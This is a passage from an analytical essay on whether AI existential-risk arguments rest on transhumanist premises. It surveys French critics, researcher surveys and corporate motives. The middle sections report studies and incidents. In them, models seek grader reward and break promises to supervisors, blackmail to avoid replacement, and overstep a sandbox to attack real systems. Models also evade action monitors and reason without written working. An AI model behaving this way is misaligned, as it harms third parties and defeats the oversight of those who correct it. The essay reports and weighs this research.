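Alexandre Moatti built on this discovery in *Aux racines du transhumanisme* (2020), a history of French writing from 1930 to 1980. He covers Carrel, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the biologist Jean Rostand, who hoped to improve the species with eugenics, drugs and changes to the chromosomes. After the war, the novelist Michel Butor used "transhumanism" to mean a wish to recover animal virtues and invent mechanical ones. French intellectuals mostly disliked the idea of the cyborg when it arrived from America in the 1960s.

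Deprez finds Moatti's book useful but objects to its definition of transhumanism. Moatti counts as transhumanist any discourse that describes or implies another kind of human being, whether it glorifies this being, fears it or just mentions it. Deprez replies that the ancient Pythagoreans and gnostics would then qualify too. So would Besnier, who fears a successor to humanity, and Rey, who fears the monitored animal. Under this definition, a warning about AI that mentioned altered humans would be transhumanist even if its author strongly opposed altering anyone.

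Deprez also complains that Moatti reduces today's movement to More's libertarian version. Moatti leaves out the techno-progressives, who want everyone to benefit from enhancement and who Deprez says are now the dominant group. They are also closer to Coutrot, who was trying to reconcile individuals with society.

Coutrot's earlier use of the word shows that a French engineer could want to remake the species without Silicon Valley's influence, but it doesn't make transhumanism French. He died in 1941, and the organised movement began in the United States half a century later.

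### What AI researchers say now

Concern about existential risk from AI may have spread well beyond the people who inherited it from transhumanism. Two large surveys of AI researchers are often contrasted on this point.

| | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online repository |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
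| Question | How probable is it that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted by hand 3,718 written answers from the more recent survey, that of 2024. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control were named by 4.0 per cent, and human disempowerment by 1.0 per cent. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. On a separate question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

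*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,321 people how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Other respondents were asked how likely this outcome was as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. Of these, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent of those asked the general question. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so these figures are not precise measurements.

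The two surveys are compatible. A parent may think her house has a 5 per cent chance of catching fire and still worry most about her son's driving. Asking people for their main worry hides how many have a lesser one, and asking for a probability may produce a number from someone who had no opinion before the survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey and framed it in terms of prediction. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. About 15 per cent of those invited took part. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent for its own survey, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed come to 4.3 per cent of the people invited.

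Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5 per cent, so the result can't have come from committed believers answering in greater numbers. This is still weak evidence, because these respondents were guessing. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because reading about the danger makes people worry, or because people who are already worried read more about it.

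Karanam, a member of the London team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk seems to have grown "out of a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a mainstream way of thinking about AI. Her evidence is that academics in the survey named the risk about as often as people in industry, and that a larger group worried about control. But the survey didn't ask people where they got the idea. It found that 5 per cent of those who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. The worry is therefore at least associated with the belief that AGI is inevitable, which a person can hold without wanting to be enhanced.

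Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer one, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that automated AI research will advance faster than people can understand or control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that research. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is also warning of a loss of control. He described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

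### When an origin counts against a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of how he thought of it.

The origin of a belief can still matter. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would show 20 whatever the temperature was, so someone who relied on it has no reason to believe that the room is at 20 degrees. The room may still be at 20 degrees, and a second thermometer could show that it is. A sound debunking argument is like discovering that the thermometer is stuck. The critic has to show that people would have come to hold the belief whether or not it was true, and that they have no other evidence for it. Even this would remove a reason for the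 belief without showing that it is false.

It is fair to suspect the early transhumanists' forecasts of wishful thinking, since people who long for a Singularity may expect one soon whether or not it is coming. Yudkowsky's fear is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it went against his own hopes. A critic could answer that he kept the forecast of superintelligence and only changed his mind about whether to welcome it. That objection was serious in 2000, when little else supported the forecast, but it is much weaker now that AI systems have settled mathematical questions that had defeated specialists for decades. Hinton shortened his own forecast because of what new systems could do, as we would expect if he were responding to evidence.

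Descent matters more when people cite the number of worried experts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that five experts are worried, and she thinks each of them is twice as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the five made up their minds separately, she should double the odds five times:

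(1 ÷ 19) × 2⁵ = 32 ÷ 19, or a probability of about 63 per cent

If four of them are only repeating the fifth, she should double the odds once, which gives 2 to 19, or slightly under 10 per cent. Real experts fall somewhere in between, and the history helps show where. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, so she shouldn't count the two as separate witnesses. Turing and Wiener are much better evidence that people can arrive at the worry without the movement, though they knew nothing about today's systems.

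People can also adopt the belief quickly after hearing a persuasive speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an evening at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised it. The newcomers may have been responding to good arguments they hadn't heard before, but a skilled speaker with bad arguments might have changed their estimates just as much.

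The same test applies to people who aren't worried. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Their salaries may have influenced them, or they may know the systems better. A reader who doesn't know which explanation is right should give their reassurance less weight, just as she should give less weight to warnings from people who all learned them from one book. But if she has read Wiener, she can consider for herself whether a machine might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it, regardless of who else has believed it.

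## Whether AI risk arguments need transhumanist premises

Since Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, others have developed his worry into a longer argument that people could lose control of AI. It has five premises:

1. Developers are building AI systems that pursue goals across many kinds of task.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
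4. Competition pushes developers to deploy systems before they have solved these problems.
5. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could do harm that nobody can reverse, and might kill everyone.

The argument gives a probability rather than a certainty, and small disagreements about the premises compound. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, puts the risk at 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, while someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance puts it at about 3 per cent.

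The French critics' charge would apply to this argument if any premise depended on a belief typical of transhumanists. The likely candidates are the beliefs that machines can be conscious, that people will be able to copy minds onto computers, and that posthumans would be better than humans, along with longtermism, which many transhumanists accept.

### Goals without consciousness

Companies already sell AI systems, called "agents", that pursue goals. Storchan (2026) explains how they work in *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, a commentary on an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An agent makes a plan, takes an action such as running a program, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, sometimes for hours without human help. According to Storchan, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to six months.

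In this argument, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards a result and changes its approach when something blocks it. If a company tells an agent to find the cheapest supplier, the other suppliers lose business whether or not the agent is conscious. Developers build agents by training them on text and practice tasks, which doesn't require copying anyone's mind.

Critics do not need to mention transhumanism to doubt that AI agents will keep improving. Rey's warning about shortages of energy and materials is one such doubt, and people can test it by looking at power stations and chip factories.

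### What training teaches

Yampolskiy's interviewers asked whether programmers could code a system to preserve humanity. He answered that developers train these models rather than code them, then run experiments to find out what the models have learned, as if studying a new animal species.

Much of the training relies on a grader, an automated process that scores a model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that has learned to do what its developers want behaves exactly like one that has learned to get high scores from the grader. Similarly, a teacher can't tell from full marks alone whether a pupil understands history or just knows what the examiner likes.

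*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then took a programming test in which it could complete the task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

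| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke the promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% of the time under the other, an odds ratio of about 68. For the earlier version, the odds ratio was about 2. The later version had broken the promise about as often before this extra training, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, so its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

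The researchers first checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They also found that training a different model to cheat on tests made it much more sensitive to what graders want, raising the average shift in its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that training can produce a goal nobody intended, and that more training can strengthen it. But they hold only for the tasks the team tested, which were mostly programming, and they don't show how the released o3 behaves, since OpenAI gave that model safety training. The team defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Researchers can measure this without deciding whether the model is conscious.

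### Means to almost any end

The claim about resources and correction is more theoretical. Émile Torres, who coined the label TESCREAL with Gebru, doubts that AI will kill everyone but clearly summarizes the reasoning in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). As Torres explains it, the "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, including self-preservation and gaining resources. A system meant to prove theorems can prove more with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. Similarly, chess players with very different plans all try to keep their queens because a queen is useful for most plans.

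A system could therefore be dangerous without being jealous, although Sadin thought that people who fear extermination assume it would be. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligence would harm people out of indifference rather than hatred. Only to illustrate this indifference, he imagines one that cools the whole planet because its calculations run better in the cold, and he admits that nothing supports this particular example.

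But in the same interview he says that AI has an instinct for self-preservation, which makes it sound like the rival Sadin had in mind. His explanation doesn't depend on an instinct, though. Developers modify or replace models that fail their tests, so only those that pass remain, including any that pass by deceiving the testers.

Storchan describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that seems to show such behaviour. The researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, from which it learned that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail to prevent its replacement in 96 per cent of tests. The researchers found similar behaviour across 16 leading models from five developers.

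This was a stress test rather than real use, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few ethical options. The model may also have recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it, which would fit Sadin's view that language models reproduce what people have already written. Even then, such an email could still harm a real executive who received it.

The claim that "most" goals have this effect is also open to doubt. A system that has to book one flight by Tuesday would gain little from a second data centre. Developers can train a system to accept correction, although the o3 results suggest that it might do so only while it expects a reward. Transhumanists have no special authority on this question of how systems pursue their goals.

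Real incidents differ from the blackmail experiment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required finding a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one system's login details to get into a security company's database.

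Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it did much the same things and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but when researchers re-ran that model, it usually continued attacking.

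Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

These incidents show that a system can do real damage while pursuing a harmless goal, in this case winning an exercise. They are much weaker evidence that systems seek resources for themselves or resist correction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to stop the task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incident as severe, although many of those records were unrelated to cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records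 and its staff.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had a similar incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), in a few runs of a cybersecurity test, agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

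### Supervision and haste

Badly trained systems would be less dangerous if people could always catch them in time. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties this method depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

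One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read the steps. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take about six minutes.

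Another problem is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one set of pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Storchan points out that a model may behave differently if it notices a test, unlike a car in a crash test.

The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try, as Mythos 5.2 did in 64 per cent of all its runs. The test measured ability rather than inclination, because the researchers asked for the escape and used a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions,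 and the institute thinks monitoring remains useful.

If supervision is getting harder, developers have a reason to wait, but each may fear that a rival won't. Rey similarly says that societies can't safely abstain from technologies that give others power. Yampolskiy recalls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that he would slow down if his competitors did, which implies that he won't slow down alone. Companies can race for customers, and countries for military strength, without anyone hoping to become posthuman.

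### From an incident to an extinction

None of this evidence shows that AI will kill everyone, or how likely that is. The damage in Anthropic's incidents was limited, and no model tried to keep itself running against its operators' wishes. For everyone to die, a system would have to be far more capable than these models and every human defence would have to fail, which no experiment can test directly.

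Forecasters therefore rely on analogies and stories. Yampolskiy compares people facing a superintelligence to squirrels, which have no idea how humans could exterminate them. The comparison explains why he can't say how the disaster would happen, but it also lets him avoid giving details that anyone could check. Torres objects to the amount of detail in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could lead to catastrophe, because each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. A forecaster can avoid both objections by arguing for a general type of danger, as a fire inspector can condemn a building without predicting how a fire would start. However, the inspector can draw on records of past fires, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to support the forecaster's argument.

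Someone can think a small chance of extinction matters without being a longtermist. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, about as many as die on the world's roads in 67 years. The calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who cares about road deaths can use it.

Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, reaches a similar conclusion. They distinguish the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. These views imply that there would be nothing bad about the species ending because everyone freely decided not to have children, but that a machine murdering everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe. Torres accepts this view with some qualifications and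 thinks it gives people strong reasons to prevent extinction.

"Further-loss views" hold that the absence of future people, or of things such as science and art, would be an additional evil. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but almost all of them condemn killing people to achieve this. People with very different views of the future can therefore agree that a superintelligence must not kill everyone.

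In 2026 a reply in the same journal, the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, objected that this conclusion is hardly new. It also criticised Torres for asking readers to imagine a superintelligence without evidence that it is a serious threat, because a dramatic danger can distract people from more pressing ones. Torres can answer that they didn't endorse the scenario and were asking only how bad it would be. But anyone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI also needs to know how likely each disaster is, and the reply is right that imagining a disaster can't show that.

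Another objection in the reply also applies to some of the French critics. Torres had used the term "digital eugenics" for ideas in an article about artificial successors to humanity. According to the reply, the article was only about what sort of successor could preserve some human value if extinction were already unavoidable. Someone can ask that question without wanting a successor.

### Losing control without a takeover

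In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) don't rely on the disputed claim that AI systems will seek resources and resist correction. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she can pay for it because her work is useful to others.

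If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, businesses stop paying workers and have less reason to produce what workers need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. These changes reinforce each other. For example, a company that profits from replacing its staff can use some of the money to lobby against laws that would protect other people's jobs.

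In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but no longer have much influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. Humanity could die out this way even if every system did what its operator asked.

Oil states are a partial test of the argument about governments. Several monarchies that live on oil revenue rather than taxes give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So people don't automatically lose political power when they stop being important as taxpayers, at least if strong institutions were already in place. However, Norwegians still do most of Norway's work, so the example can't show what would happen if machines did it.

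*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Rey would object to that assumption too. But none of the steps in these scenarios requires conscious machines or copied minds, and Kulveit and colleagues plainly don't think it would be good for machines to take over from people.

Their scenario is close to Sadin's *anhumanité*, in which people gradually stop intervening in the course of events. Both scenarios result from ordinary incentives and involve no tyrant or rebellious machine.

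Sadin thinks people lose something as soon as they stop judging and speaking for themselves, even if the machine serves them well. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with the loss of bargaining power, and with what happens to people whom nobody needs any more. They also explain how a loss of judgement could lead to material ruin, which Sadin does not.

Kulveit and colleagues also give Sadin a reason to doubt his remedy of refusal. They expect those who resist the pressure to automate to be displaced by those who don't. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may end up poorer and weaker than one whose citizens have lost theirs.

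Redistribution has a similar problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and strengthening democratic institutions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

In their view, even the milder outcome would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what to use its resources for. People who care only about comfort might reject this value judgement. Sadin could hardly do so, because he has complained since 2016 that people are losing the power to make decisions collectively.

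### Counting people who do not exist yet

The French critics' charge does apply to some arguments for preventing extinction. According to Torres, longtermists have estimated that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people living in simulations on planet-sized computers. If their lives were good, human extinction would prevent all that happiness. Torres quotes three longtermists, including the philosopher Peter Singer, as writing that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction", because they considered the absence of future generations the worst thing. Singer seems to have moved away from this view since.

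The argument from 10⁵⁸ digital people depends on most of the transhumanist premises that critics suspect lie behind it. It assumes that computer programs could be conscious, since an unconscious program has no happiness to lose. It also assumes that filling the universe with such beings would be good, and that their absence would be a loss even though none of them has ever existed.

The figure of 10⁵⁸ lives also outweighs every other consideration. If a project reduced the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Nobody could measure such a small reduction, so the founder of almost any project could claim to have achieved it. The essayists are right to suspect that the calculation functions as a creed here.

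Counting digital people also affects which solutions someone can accept. A person who cares about those now alive could be content if nobody ever built a superintelligence, but someone who hopes for 10⁵⁸ digital people may see a permanent ban as almost as bad as extinction, because it might prevent those people from ever existing.

The disagreement can be hard to see because writers define "human" differently. Torres reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, humanity could survive even if every member of our species died. Besnier's complaint about people who welcome a successor applies well to this usage.

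But transhumanists aren't the only people concerned about future generations. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if the species lasted another ten million years, and he wasn't counting digital people. Torres also classes Günther Anders and Hans Jonas as further-loss theorists. Anders wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who has already died, because nobody would remember them. Jonas thought that humans must survive because only they can take moral responsibility. Besnier draws on both philosophers and Rey draws on Anders, so neither essayist can dismiss concern for humanity's future as a purely Californian idea.

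### Abundance and ruin

Rey had Bostrom in mind when he described marvellous promises made against a background of existential threat, but the description fits the heads of AI companies better. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Torres also quotes an interview from that year in which Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

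In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that AI could defeat most diseases and might double the human lifespan, one of the oldest transhumanist hopes. He also wrote that he disliked it when company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. His company, Anthropic, also publishes reports on how its models broke into other people's computers.

The promise of abundance is offered as a reason to build AI systems despite the risk, and the argument that people could lose control of them doesn't depend on it. Similarly, the hope that an operation will cure a patient gives him a reason to accept the danger of dying from it, but doesn't change how real that danger is. The French critics therefore have good reason to criticize a company leader who justifies a risk to everyone by promising very long lives and limitless wealth, particularly since most of the people who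 would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

Even without any such promise, a leader could justify building dangerous systems by saying that someone less careful would otherwise build them first. That justification depends on the race between companies and countries.

### Alignment as a technical fix

Morozov's criticism of solutionism raises a different problem, which would remain even if every AI researcher rejected transhumanism. Aligning a system with someone's intentions doesn't settle whose intentions it should follow. Suppose a ministry wants to spend less on disability benefits and buys a system that finds lawful reasons to reject as many claims as possible. The system may be perfectly aligned with the ministry, but claimants would still be right to object to the policy, and better training would only make the system carry it out more faithfully.

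Catholic writers have made this objection while sharing the fear of losing control. Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that people have a moral duty to make sure AI never becomes humanity's master. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that it isn't enough to call for "the moralization of machines", which he identified with alignment. *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, by an associate researcher at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic institution in Paris, replies that alignment work is still necessary but needs a broader framework, including public institutions where people can deliberate about AI.

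Kulveit and colleagues agree that aligning individual systems is not enough, because a whole society can drift from what people want while each system follows its instructions. But their proposal is open to Morozov's criticism. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", and define a society's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want. They suggest tracking this with measures such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the complexity of new laws. Politics is partly how people work out what they want, and they often continue to disagree. A town that argues for two years about a bypass may look badly aligned by such a measure, although the argument may be the best thing about its politics. Kulveit and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they say it is unclear what it would mean for a large, complex system to serve individuals' interests.

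Some of the problem is nevertheless technical. Voters can decide how much risk from a bridge is acceptable, but they still need engineers to make it stand up. Similarly, a parliament can require AI agents to keep their promises to the people who supervise them, but a vote would not by itself make the agents comply. The later version of o3 usually broke such a promise when it expected a reward for doing so.

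## Who gains from the warnings, and what each side demands

Many of the people who warn about AI also sell it, so critics ask what they gain from the warnings. Some say that talk of extinction advertises the product and protects large companies from competition. Others say it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because either can be true without the other. A campaigner with nothing to sell, for example, can still distract people from present harm.

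### Executives who warn and build

A chief executive who says that his next model might escape human control also implies that it will be extremely capable, and an investor may care only about the capability. An article in The Wire Science suggests another motive, which is that talking about a hypothetical threat requires much less of AI companies than dealing with the harm they already cause. Writing an essay on the dangers of superintelligence takes little of the Anthropic chief executive's time, whereas in 2025 the company agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

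Warnings could also protect large companies if governments respond with expensive rules. If a licence to train advanced models cost 5 million euros a year, a company with sales of 10 billion euros would pay 0.05 per cent of its sales, while a start-up with sales of 20 million would pay 25 per cent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should license models above a certain level of ability. He wanted to exempt less capable models, which would have spared most start-ups but not those trying to catch up with OpenAI.

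But OpenAI's lobbying in Europe doesn't fit this theory well. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, which the European Union was then preparing. A company that wanted strict rules to burden its rivals would have welcomed that classification. The episode supports the simpler suspicion that executives are willing to warn people as long as they aren't required to act on the warning themselves.

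In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't require them to do anything. None of the three signed an October 2025 appeal in which campaigners asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

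Altman and Amodei have continued to warn about advanced AI while building it. At a summit on AI in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that "true superintelligence" could appear within a couple of years, and suggested an international body like the agency that inspects nuclear sites. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had published a long essay about the risks of advanced AI, including its use to make biological weapons. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had already called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about such systems while building them, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

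Amodei may sincerely believe that a less careful company would build the technology if he didn't. But acting on this belief makes him rich, so other people should check his reasoning before relying on it. LeCun wasn't a neutral judge either, since he worked for a competitor and thought that language models, Anthropic's main product, were heading for a technical dead end.

### A company can also profit from dismissing the risk

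Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of the AI start-up Mistral, made the best-known French version of the charge in interviews with *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. *Le Monde* reported his answer to Altman and Amodei in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He called such warnings "mostly distraction tactics" and said they were crafted very deliberately to divert attention. He thinks the extreme risks are still science fiction and the real danger in the near future is that AI will influence how people think and vote on a massive scale. He pointed out that the people who talk about extreme risks control the tools that could do this.

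Sadin has the same fear about chatbots, but Mistral makes a chatbot too. A voter in Lyon who asks it about a candidate's record depends on Mistral's choices, just as she would depend on OpenAI's if she used ChatGPT. Mensch proposes decentralised AI built on open models, which countries and institutions would own and run themselves. European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* called this a pitch for Mistral's own approach. Mistral has published many of its models for others to download and modify, so a law against releasing dangerous models in that form would hurt it more than it would hurt a company that keeps its models on its own computers. In the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act, Mistral also argued against binding rules for general-purpose models.

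Mensch criticises Silicon Valley in terms that Sadin's readers would recognise. Hogg (2025) reports that he attributed American executives' talk of machines surpassing people to a "very religious" fascination. In January 2026 he told engineering students that he and his partners had founded Mistral in France partly because they didn't believe in the "technosolutionism" of the American West, according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). Criticism of Silicon Valley's beliefs can therefore help to sell French software. Sadin would hardly welcome this, since he thinks successful French start-ups only complete the process he calls silicolonisation.

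Altman would have a commercial reason to warn about AI, and Mensch would have one to reassure people, whether or not AI was dangerous. Their statements are therefore weak evidence about whether it is.

### Warnings that cost something

People who lose money by giving a warning are harder to accuse of advertising. *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?* (Stubbs, 2026), in the French magazine *Causeur*, describes leading Silicon Valley figures who have resigned because AI's growing autonomy frightens them, and who say AI could go as far as killing humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed the refusal would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them.

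Someone who resigns can gain in other ways, for example by becoming famous, selling a book or raising money for a new institute. A charity that fights a danger also depends on donors who believe the danger is real. But these people don't profit when a customer buys a ChatGPT subscription, so critics who accuse them of advertising it would have to explain what else they gain.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is also evidence against the charge. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

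These details are poor advertising. A firm that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices needs one that pays only those it is told to. A vague remark that AI might one day end the world may impress such a customer, but a report that this year's model deceives people probably won't. OpenAI also gave up any revenue from the model in the weeks before it had a replacement.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the sacrifice was limited. A carmaker also holds back a model with faulty brakes, because crashes hurt its business as well as drivers. OpenAI's decision shows that the company treats misalignment as a real defect in its products, but not that it would give up a profitable model to reduce a small risk of extinction. Customers would punish it much more readily for a deceptive assistant than for a risk that has not yet come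 true.

The charge fails most clearly against campaigners who want to stop the product. Pause IA, a French group that belongs to the international PauseAI movement, tells readers not to let AI companies gamble with everyone's future. If its campaign succeeded, OpenAI would have no new, more powerful model to sell. Its warnings may still impress some investors, but so may any warning about a powerful technology, and people could avoid this only by staying silent about real dangers.

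### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The second charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) consider the real danger to be the harm AI may do to democracy. Critics who go further and say that talk of extinction distracts people assume that people have limited concern and direct it at the most dramatic threat.

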